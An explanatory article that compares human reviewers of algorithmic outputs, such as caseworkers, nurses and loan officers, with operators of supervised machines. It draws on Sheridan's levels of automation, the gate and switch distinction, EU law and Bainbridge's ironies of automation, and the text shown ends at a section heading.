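# Human review of algorithmic outputs compared with supervisory control of machines

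## Operators who supervise machines and reviewers who check outputs

In supervisory control, a person called an operator sets goals for an automatic machine, watches it run and steps in when needed. Engineers named it in the 1960s while looking for ways to handle objects on the sea floor and the moon from a safe distance. The idea later spread to aircraft, power stations and chemical plants.

Human review of algorithmic outputs is a newer job than supervising machines. A computer produces a risk score, a diagnosis or a proposed action, and a reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it. Operators and reviewers both provide human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Lawmakers now rely heavily on such oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act treats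 it as a main way of reducing risk. But much of the older research on how overseers fail concerns operators, and it is unclear how much of it applies to reviewers.

### Where supervisory control came from

The supervision of machines began with mechanical hands. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan dates the first modern mechanical hands to about 1945, when Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed linkages that let a worker handle radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the cables in these devices, and the addition of closed-circuit television allowed the worker to be any distance away.

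A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back, so a person on earth who closes a remote gripper on a rock there waits that long to see it move. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple handling task with a signal delay. They reported that, under certain circumstances, they could predict the time needed from measures of performance that did not depend on the delay.

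In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) reports William Ferrell's finding that people can handle objects remotely despite a delay, which some engineers had supposed was impossible. Ferrell suggested that people would cope by making a move, waiting to see the result, and then making the next one. This is slow, and may be intolerably so when the delay is long and the task is complicated.

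Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit under computer control that could make limited decisions of its own while a person supervised it from home base. McCandlish, writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same year, hoped that a rich enough command language would let the human stop being an "operator" and become a "supervisor". People who supervise machines are still called operators, however.

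McCandlish also tried the arrangement in a simple computer simulation. A screen showed the subject a pair of fingers, a rectangular block and a hole in the ground, and the subject used knobs and switches to pick up the block and put it in the hole. For the fiddly parts, the subject could switch on one of three short automatic programs. One grasped and lifted the block, one searched for the hole, and one lowered the block and let go. While a program ran, the subject's steering had no effect, but the subject could switch the program off at any moment.

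In a toy task with a block and a hole, McCandlish found that the supervisory mode had some advantage when the task was hard to do directly, but it required more training. The programs relieved the strain of close watching more than they saved time. He also noted anecdotally that, even in this simple task, subjects wanted a picture during the automatic stretches to stay confident that the program was doing what they had intended.

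There is a case for supervisory control even when signals arrive without delay because, as Sheridan notes, a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person to an approaching collision or a slipping load. In the 188-page *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their arms and sensors. They considered how the person's role changes with the degree of automation, which is the subject of the ten-level scale for which later writers mostly remember the work. They also covered tasks such as search and the recovery of objects, and the theoretical models then available for a person supervising a partly autonomous machine.

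### The operator's five functions

The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with office life. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator to a boss who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part.

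In the strict sense of "supervisory control", the computer must also close a control loop. It acts on the world through motors or valves, senses the result and adjusts its next action, without waiting for the person. Engineers call the loop "closed" because one can start at any point in the diagram and trace a path back to it (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005, *The Human Side of Automation*).

Sheridan divides the operator's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For example, an engineer on a ship might have to use an unmanned vehicle with a mechanical arm to remove a corroded nut from a valve on the sea bed.

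She plans by deciding which parts of the job the computer should do by itself and when it should stop. She teaches the computer this plan by guiding the arm to the nut, recording the position, and entering a short routine of gripping, turning and pulling that repeats until the nut comes free. She monitors the arm as it works by watching the camera picture and the force readings, and makes small adjustments to its settings. If the grip slips, she intervenes by interrupting the routine and moving the arm herself. Afterwards she learns, perhaps that rusted nuts need a firmer grip, and uses this to improve her next plan.

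The supervisor performs these functions on different timescales. She alternates between monitoring and adjusting within moments. She takes longer to return to teaching after an intervention, and what she learns may not change her planning until the next job. Her work is intermittent and mostly mental, whereas the hot-cell worker's was continuous and mostly manual.

The choice of five functions matters little. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists discovering a failure as a separate function, and Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosing the problem separately, so both lists have six. The longer lists have the advantage of making it clear that an operator has to notice that something is wrong before she can step in.

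### The reviewer and the loop

A caseworker in a child-protection office handles a phone call from a neighbour who is worried about a family. Software combines the agency's records on that family into a risk score, say 17 out of 20, and recommends a home visit. Nothing happens until the caseworker accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means changing or rejecting it. She might override it because she sees that the records belong to another family with the same surname. Once she has decided, she opens the next case.

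The founders of supervisory control would not have counted a person who reviews a computer's advice as a supervisor. Sheridan wrote in 1984 that computer advice-givers, such as those for medical diagnosis, "are not supervisory control systems as we will define them". An advice-giver answers questions and leaves the action to the person, whereas a computer under supervisory control acts itself, for example by turning a nut from an undersea vehicle. Sheridan already knew of plans to install advice-givers in nuclear power plants, where an operator would work with both kinds of computer.

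AI agents have made the two roles even harder to tell apart. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, writing code and running it. Overseers of earlier systems mostly checked a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, for correctness. Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents stop during their work to ask the user for approval. Someone who approves an agent's request to delete a file is both reviewing an output and supervising a process that is still running.

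People describe both the caseworker and the agent's user as a "human in the loop". The loop was originally the engineers' closed loop. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, recalls that by the 1940s researchers were describing the human controller of a tank or an aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for machines. The person was literally part of the loop, between the display and the controls.

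Since then the phrase has taken on at least three meanings, which Mitchell and colleagues describe briefly. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human authorises serious actions. In machine learning, the human supplies labels and corrections that developers can use to train the system further. These purposes can overlap. A user who approves an agent's next step may be both checking for mistakes and giving permission, and the developer may later use the approval as training data.

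"Human in the loop" is a broad phrase. In machine learning, it can describe a person who labels images, even though that work doesn't protect anyone. A narrower sense is more useful for comparing operators with reviewers. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no output takes effect without a person's contribution. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by default, and a person can stop or change what it does.

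The caseworker is in the loop, whereas an old-fashioned lift attendant was on the loop. The lift doors closed automatically, and the attendant pressed a button to reopen them if he saw a passenger coming. Sheridan and Hennessy give this as the simplest case of supervisory control. The same arrangement is also used when the stakes are much higher. According to Hawley and colleagues, American forces in both Gulf wars used the Patriot air-defence system against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it.

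### Words for how oversight fails

Researchers have a stock of terms for what can go wrong, and several of them sound more alike than they are.

Hawley and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's three-part definition of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The engineer on the ship has situation awareness if she sees that the arm is holding the nut, understands that the thread is nearly free, and expects the next pull to remove it. Automation can make this awareness harder to maintain, which is one of the problems Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

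Overload means more items, or more information per item, than a person can examine properly in the time available. Ninety referrals to review before five o'clock would overload the caseworker, and so would a single referral with a three-hundred-page file and ten minutes to read it. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that an operator of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. They wanted designers to show her only the information needed for a decision.

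When almost nothing happens, operators become less likely to detect a rare event the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An operator may spot a slipping grip in the first ten minutes and miss the same kind of slip in the second hour.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. People often forget that this definition includes a standard for how much checking is enough. Someone who rarely checks a machine is being sensible if the machine rarely fails and its failures do little harm. Calling a reviewer complacent therefore requires some idea of how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

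Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warning, instead of checking for oneself. The caseworker makes an error of omission if she misses a child in danger because the software gave the family a low score and raised no flag. She makes an error of commission if she orders a visit because of a high score that came from the wrong family's records. Complacency and automation bias overlap, since a reviewer who hardly checks will usually follow the machine. But a reviewer can also read every file carefully and still be swayed by the score.

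The remaining terms come from counting decisions, using categories from signal detection theory. Engineers developed the theory during the Second World War to describe radar and sonar, and psychologists later applied it, as Sheridan recounts, to people trying to pick out a signal from noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a wrong output, and each decision falls into one of four categories.

| | Reviewer rejects the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
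|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The base rate of errors is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

Rejecting more outputs does not prove better oversight, because when few outputs are wrong, even a low false-alarm rate can make most rejections mistaken. Suppose the caseworker sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, a base rate of 5 percent. She rejects 40 of the wrong ones, a hit rate of 80 percent, and 95 of the 950 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Of her 135 overrides, 95, or about 70 percent, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

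The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator can trust a machine too much or too little. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems to them, whatever its real quality, and that an operator who trusts a good system too little may spend a great deal of time on needless checks.

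An office also cannot easily fill in the four boxes for its own reviewers. If the caseworker accepts a low score and nobody visits the family, the agency may never find out whether the score was right. One remedy is for a tester to plant a known error in a reviewer's work to see whether she catches it.

Comparing operators with reviewers raises three main questions. The first is how alike the two roles are, and whether we can learn anything about caseworkers from findings on pilots and plant operators. The second is what weakens oversight in each role, and whether overload and deference to the machine work the same way in a control room and an office. The third is how to measure the quality of oversight when an approval looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer read the file.

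## How the human role has been classified

Engineers first classified the human role by how much of a job the machine does. Later writers on AI have instead classified it by what would happen if the person did nothing. This separates operators from reviewers more clearly, but neither approach shows whether a particular person is doing the job well.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known classification comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles, which ranks ten ways of sharing a job between a person and a computer. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reprints the scale, which is paraphrased below.

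| Level | How the computer and the person share the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does all the work and hands the result to the computer to carry out. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow. |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, and the person may or may not take it. |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
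| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the person early enough for her to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if she asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person. |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell the person. |

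The child-protection caseworker is at about level 3, because the software suggests a home visit but she does not have to order one. The operators who monitored the Patriot air-defence system in its automatic mode were at about level 6, if they had time to stop a launch.

The scale combines several things that can vary separately. From level 2 to level 4, the computer's influence over the choice increases. At level 5, the computer also begins to carry out the choice. From level 7 to level 9, it does the whole job, and the levels differ only in how much the person is told.

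Tsamados and colleagues report that Sheridan later described the scale as a rudimentary idea, which he had offered as a way to think about machine behaviour and human roles. He never meant it as a guide for designers. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan expressing surprise in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels.

### A level for each stage

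*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a computer can do nearly all of one part of a job and very little of another.

One example is software that helps a nurse in an emergency department decide which patients should see a doctor first. It acquires information by collecting and displaying each patient's heart rate, blood pressure and past diagnoses, which is about level 7. It analyses this information by calculating the chance that the patient will soon need intensive care. The analysis is at level 8 because the software shows how it reached the figure only if the nurse asks. The decision is at level 3 because the software suggests one of five urgency categories, but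 she need not follow the suggestion. The action is at level 5 because the software moves the patient to the right place in the queue once she confirms a category.

No single number would describe this tool. The breakdown by stage also shows where the nurse is likely to miss a mistake. She can easily reject a category that looks wrong for the patient in front of her. But if a loose sensor sends a false oxygen reading, the error enters two stages before her decision, and she will find it only if she checks the figures behind the suggestion.

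Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe choosing and carrying out actions, so they fit some tasks only loosely, such as collecting blood-pressure readings.

### Critics and defenders of the levels

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that higher levels of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but made performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

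Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic plant simulators, doubt that such findings apply to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used non-student participants. They found little sign of a consistent pattern in those four experiments and one of their own with nuclear plant operators.

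Some airlines also tried to use the levels and gave up on them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the American aviation regulator that describes airlines that had written a simple ladder of levels into their policies for pilots. Several of them concluded from experience that no such ladder existed. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, and it is often unclear which combination is "higher". The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

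The other case comes from oil drilling. At a workshop in 2014, an engineer from the oil-services company Schlumberger said that a technical group on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings on the levels. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. The response at one workshop is thin evidence, and weaker than the airline case, because the airlines had tried the levels in daily work.

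Giving each stage its own scale would address part of the airlines' complaint. But Jamieson and Skraaning worry that with enough separate scales, researchers would end up describing each workplace individually and lose the general predictions that designers wanted.

Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, an engineer who defends the levels of automation. By their account, Kaber accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent but still finds the levels useful, hopes that finer-grained versions will predict better, and thinks designers should not discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of an alternative is no reason to trust a model that predicts poorly, especially in work where mistakes can kill people.

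Other defenders dispute the evidence. In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning published data from a process-control simulation that they said contradicted the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results could not support such a strong conclusion. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms and remained sceptical.

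The two sides disagree mainly about whether the levels predict how well trained people do complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict performance in simple tasks. A reviewer's work is hard to classify as simple or complex, since clicking "accept" is simple but judging whether a child is in danger is not. For now, it is safer to use the levels to describe a reviewer's job than to predict how well she will do it.

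Shneiderman has a different objection to the scale. It runs in a single line from human control to automation, so giving the machine more authority means giving the person less. He admits that he repeated this idea in his own textbook. He now prefers a chart with separate axes for human control and automation, so that a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for instance, is highly automated and lets a surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand. An airbag is automatic and leaves no time for human control. Riding a bicycle involves a lot of human control and little automation.

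This is a good point about tools, but it applies less well to a single approval. A triage category either can or cannot take effect without the nurse's agreement, and a better screen does not change that, though it may help her use her authority well.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest why the levels have disappointed people. They use the military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a person observes, orients herself, decides and acts. The levels mostly describe who decides and who acts, but the failures critics list, such as losing track of what the system is doing, are largely failures of orientation. The triage nurse's final say over every category does not help her if she has misunderstood what the software took into account.

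### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the others, although the scale makes all the steps look alike. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux compare the person whose approval is required to a gate, and the person who can only veto to a switch.

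The difference is clear when the person is away. Suppose the triage nurse leaves her desk to help with a cardiac arrest. If the software needs her approval, new patients wait unsorted until she comes back. If it sorts patients by itself and gives her five minutes to object, the queue keeps moving, but any wrong category takes effect.

Baum and Laux classify a gate as in the loop and a switch as on the loop. They base this distinction on cause and effect rather than on how closely the person is involved.

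The definition describes the whole process, so we may not be able to tell from a single case which arrangement is in place. When a person on the loop intervenes, the outcome depends on her just as it would if her approval were required. An overridden triage category, for example, looks the same under both arrangements. To tell them apart, we have to know what would have happened if she had done nothing.

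The person also needs enough time to use a stop switch. Sheridan and Verplank described level 6 as giving the person plenty of time to stop the action, whereas in the 2000 version, which Baum and Laux quote, she has only "a restricted time to veto". At some point, the time must be too short to matter. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for the person in the car to correct it, so she is not meaningfully on the loop at that moment.

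Most operators in supervisory control are switches, because the machine runs by itself until they step in. Most reviewers of risk scores and diagnoses are gates, because an output takes effect only after they review it. When a gate is overloaded, a backlog builds up, which managers will notice and may press the reviewer to clear. No backlog forms when a switch is overloaded, because the outputs that nobody examined have already taken effect.

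The same person can be both a gate and a switch. Baum and Laux describe a car that prompts the driver to confirm each lane change but reroutes around traffic automatically unless she overrides it. She is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, so we have to specify the process before calling someone either one.

The human role is easy to misclassify in medical screening. Suppose a clinic's software scans mammograms and shows the radiologist only the ones it flags. She is a gate for the flagged scans, since no patient gets a follow-up test without her decision. For the other scans she is neither a gate nor a switch, because she never sees them. The clinic could truthfully say it has a human in the loop, even though nobody would catch a cancer that the software missed.

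Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached her judgement without the machine. They call the arrangement complementary when she could, as with a judge who reads a risk score but can also weigh the law and the facts of the case independently. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not form the same judgement without it, so they call that arrangement hybrid. They accept that many cases fall in between.

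The hybrid arrangement makes checking difficult. One example is a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After she has used the system for a long time, her sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from it. She can still override it, but she will tend to worry about the same patients it flags, so she is a weaker check than her authority suggests.

### Stepping in during operation, afterwards or in advance

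Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by timing. In the synchronous form, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in before an output takes effect. In the asynchronous form, she reviews logs or audits daily or weekly and changes the system's settings, which helps with later cases but does not change past decisions. In the anticipatory form, she sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Setting limits in advance resembles the planning and teaching in Sheridan's account of the operator.

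In this classification, "synchronous" review can be slow. One example is an office that releases its decisions only after someone has reviewed them in a batch. This counts as synchronous because the reviewer can still change a decision before it affects anyone. But if the office cannot release anything until the reviewer has finished, the reviewer is a gate by the classification's own definition, and the example belongs under "in the loop".

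Baum and Laux think that the anticipatory form may suit AI agents, which can act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to follow each step. For instance, a user could forbid an agent to delete files and then leave it to work. However, this approach only protects against dangers that someone has thought of first. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about control in general. Engineers can set strict limits on a fuel pump because they know the system and the situations in which it will operate. Manheim and Homewood think it is impossible to design controls that limit a system's failures when the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system may do.

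Appeals to a human reviewer are common and matter a great deal in law, but they do not fit any of the three timings. For example, a patient may complain that the software gave her too low a priority, and a doctor may then look at her case and move her up the queue. This review is not synchronous, because the doctor acts after the decision has taken effect. It is not asynchronous either, because he corrects the decision itself, whereas asynchronous review changes only later ones.

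### Whether a mandatory sign-off is oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene if necessary so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They claim that routine approval alone is not oversight. A person who clicks "approve" on every output without judging it is in the loop but does not meet this definition.

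Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to sign off every triage category before it takes effect. On Monday night, the nurse signs 200 categories in an hour, or one every eighteen seconds, without looking at the patients. On Tuesday night, a colleague signs 20 in an hour, looking at each patient and changing two of the categories. Both nurses are gates under the same rule, but only the second checks the categories she signs. Baum and Laux are right to the extent that a sign-off rule does not produce oversight by itself.

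One view is that an overseer, in that role, always stands outside the process that produces the decision and can only switch it on or off. A nurse who must sign off on what the software recommends is a difficult case for this view. She monitors the software, intervenes when it is wrong and reduces harm to patients, but nothing happens without her signature, so she also seems to be part of the process.

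Baum and Laux would say that the nurse is part of the process when she signs and oversees it when she checks. But she does both in a single act, since she intervenes by refusing to sign. The definition still works if the process ends when the software suggests a category, because the nurse then corrects it from outside. But this makes her status as an overseer depend on where we draw the boundary of the process. It is simpler to say that a sign-off step can provide oversight if the person signing really checks.

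Separating the two roles is still useful, because they can conflict. The nurse who signs has a queue to clear, which gives her a reason to trust the software. Baum and Laux suggest that someone higher up in the organisation should look at patterns across many decisions. They also suggest showing the signer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish "control" from "oversight". They use "control" for technical and operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for governance, and for finding and repairing failures afterwards or giving organisations a reason to avoid them. The distinction draws on research into company boards, where control means the power to start, limit or stop an activity and oversight means watching what others do.

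On Manheim and Homewood's account, a human in the loop exercises control. The nurse who signs off triage categories controls the software, and a hospital committee that studies her decisions every month oversees it. They therefore agree with Baum and Laux that being in the loop is not the same as oversight, but for a different reason. Baum and Laux look at whether the process can run without the person, while Manheim and Homewood look mainly at when the person acts and whether the person's job is operational.

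Live monitoring falls between oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood call it active oversight, although it happens while the system is running and can prevent a failure. They explain that it can do so only by triggering some form of control. For example, an operator who sees a machine going wrong still needs a working stop button.

Passive oversight doesn't require anyone to watch continuously. It can provide a remedy, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it, which is often possible. Investigators cannot reverse a plane crash, but they may prevent another. The patient's appeal clearly belongs in this category, since Manheim and Homewood list appeals to a human among the ways of repairing automated decisions.

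Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that some labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, a human inspector rejects faulty goods from an automated production line. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate systems, but is a human in the loop if they are treated as one. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management, but they want managers to state the purpose of the inspection and how it achieves that purpose.

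However the role is classified, the person has to be able to detect a failure. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software as it makes them, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Adding an approval button would let a developer block a change but would not help her understand it.

### Supervisors and teammates

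Tsamados and colleagues question whether supervisory control suits foundation models, which are recent AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. They think supervisory control depends too much on a fixed division of work, which fails when something unexpected happens.

Foundation models make the problem worse. They process information faster than a person can follow. They may respond differently to the same request, so it is hard to know what behaviour is normal. They are also poor at recognising tasks they cannot do, and may not warn the person when to step in.

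Tsamados and colleagues also note that these models can do more by themselves than older systems but depend more on people to write instructions, check the answers and correct them. Someone drafting a report with a chatbot may step in every minute, although on the ten-level scale more automation should leave the person with less to do.

"Negative control" means stepping in when something goes wrong. "Positive control" has been proposed as an addition, in which the person contributes throughout and shapes what the system does. It is modelled on human-machine teaming, where a person and an AI system share out the work as they go and produce the result together. Team members need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, and good ways to communicate changes.

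This proposal has two difficulties. Researchers on teaming have mostly studied how to improve performance, and Tsamados and colleagues concede that human control has not been central to that research. They also say that shared understanding is probably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, because people cannot easily interpret or predict these models. Shneiderman rejects the comparison with teammates altogether. He argues that designers who stop thinking of computers as teammates will build better tools and make human responsibility clearer.

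A teammate may also make a poor checker. Someone who has spent an hour writing a report with a chatbot has helped to make the report's mistakes, and may find them harder to see than a colleague reading it for the first time. Teaming is a good description of the way many people now work with AI, but if it replaces supervision altogether, someone outside the team still has to review the result.

### Which role European law requires

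Tsamados and colleagues distinguish two reasons for human control. A person may need to step in because the machine has malfunctioned, or because the decision calls for legal or moral judgement by someone who can answer for it. European law reflects both reasons. It requires human approval before some outputs are acted on, and it requires that people be able to stop some systems while they are running.

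Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read this as requiring a human in the loop, or a gate. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but she can then contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. This is a right of appeal, so when there is no gate, the law relies on a human who steps in after the decision.

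In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to argue that Article 22 requires only that a human take part, even as a rubber stamp. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, and the case began when a lender refused someone a loan. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

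The court considered how much the score influenced the outcome. Under Baum and Laux's definition, by contrast, the loan officer is a gate whenever the loan cannot go ahead without him, even if he always follows the score. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot settle what legally counts as a decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Baum and Laux read this as requiring that people have a working way to intervene. They argue that a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect the public better than someone whose approval is required but who approves everything.

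Their reading fits most of Article 14, but the article also requires human approval in one situation. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The lawmakers evidently thought that required approval could be a form of oversight, as long as the approvers were competent and checked separately.

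These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

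## Arguments about why oversight fails: knowledge, practice and load

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems rest on the assumption that a competent person with a working stop button will know when to press it. Four decades earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the hard parts harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, and only some of her argument applies to a person who reads case files.

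### Bainbridge's argument

Designers tend to think operators are unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may be no better than a beginner. If she takes over and the plant starts to swing, she cannot easily tell whether the original fault or her own clumsy correction is the cause. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

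An operator's knowledge of the plant fades if she does not use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and lectures are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. People who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

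Citing early vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators keep a written log of the readings, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Training and good alarms might partly solve these problems, but they do not help with the last step of the argument, which applies even to a skilled, alert operator. A company installs a computer because it makes some decision better than she can, weighing more variables more quickly and by more exact rules. She therefore cannot check the computer's working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If her judgement was too poor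 to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the computer's.

Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The plant could shut itself down where that is simple and cheap. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault by correcting for it. If an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them slowly enough, and by methods simple enough, for the operator to follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often just to keep the operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The same objection applies to planting errors in a reviewer's work.

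### How a reviewer's work differs

| Feature | Operator of a plant or vehicle | Reviewer of separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Often arrives within seconds or minutes | Arrives months later, or never |
| Pace | The process sets it | A case can often wait |
| Unit of work | One continuous process | Many separate cases |
| Standard of correctness | Often a target, such as a temperature range | Often a judgement that colleagues might dispute |
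| Practice | Long quiet periods, then a sudden crisis | Decisions all day, with the machine's answer in view |
| Power to act | Can take over or shut down the process | Can change one output, but seldom the system |

Reviewers' biggest advantage over machine operators is that they have more time. Bainbridge called the operator's monitoring task impossible "in real time", and concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. Unlike a plant operator, who cannot pause a reactor while deciding what to do, a child-protection caseworker who doubts a risk score can put the file aside, ring the child's school and come back to it in the afternoon.

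Bainbridge's last step also assumes that the operator and the computer have the same information. The caseworker who spots a mixed-up family record does not need to recalculate the score, because she has information that the software lacks. But if a bank asks a clerk to confirm fraud scores using only the data that went into them, he can do no more than repeat the calculation more slowly, and Bainbridge's argument applies to him almost unchanged.

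Reviewers get less feedback than operators. An operator who turns a valve too far soon sees the result, but a caseworker rarely learns what happened to the families nobody visited. Bainbridge thought that knowledge of a system develops only through use and feedback. If so, long experience may make a reviewer faster and more confident without making her better at spotting errors.

The argument about practice applies only partly to reviewers. A reviewer has to make a decision on every file, unlike an operator watching a dial that rarely moves. However, she can click "accept" as absent-mindedly as an operator can fill in a log. Most of her practice may also come from judging cases with the algorithm's score in front of her, which is a different skill from judging them without it.

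Working on separate cases has a similar trade-off. The caseworker can start each file afresh instead of keeping track of a changing process, but a fault that affects many files slightly is hard to see one file at a time. She may never notice that the software scores every family in one district too high. Even if she does, she can usually correct only individual cases, which leaves the fault in place for the next family. Overriding a score takes no manual skill, unlike steadying a plant.

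A reviewer can also reread the evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. According to the model's annotations, human review could have reached the error in 33 percent of the runs, compared with 74 percent for an independent judge that read the unused evidence. These last two figures are weak because no people took part in the runs and nobody reran them with a reviewer in place. The study is stronger evidence that the records often contain clues than that a busy person would find them.

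Agents also take away some of the reviewer's advantages, because they work quickly and each step depends on the ones before. In the runs where Wang and colleagues could compare when an error entered with when it became visible, the typical error entered about a fifth of the way through and surfaced much later. Someone who approves only the last step would have to read back through most of the run to find it. Waiting may also be unsafe, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop buttons and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible.

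### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

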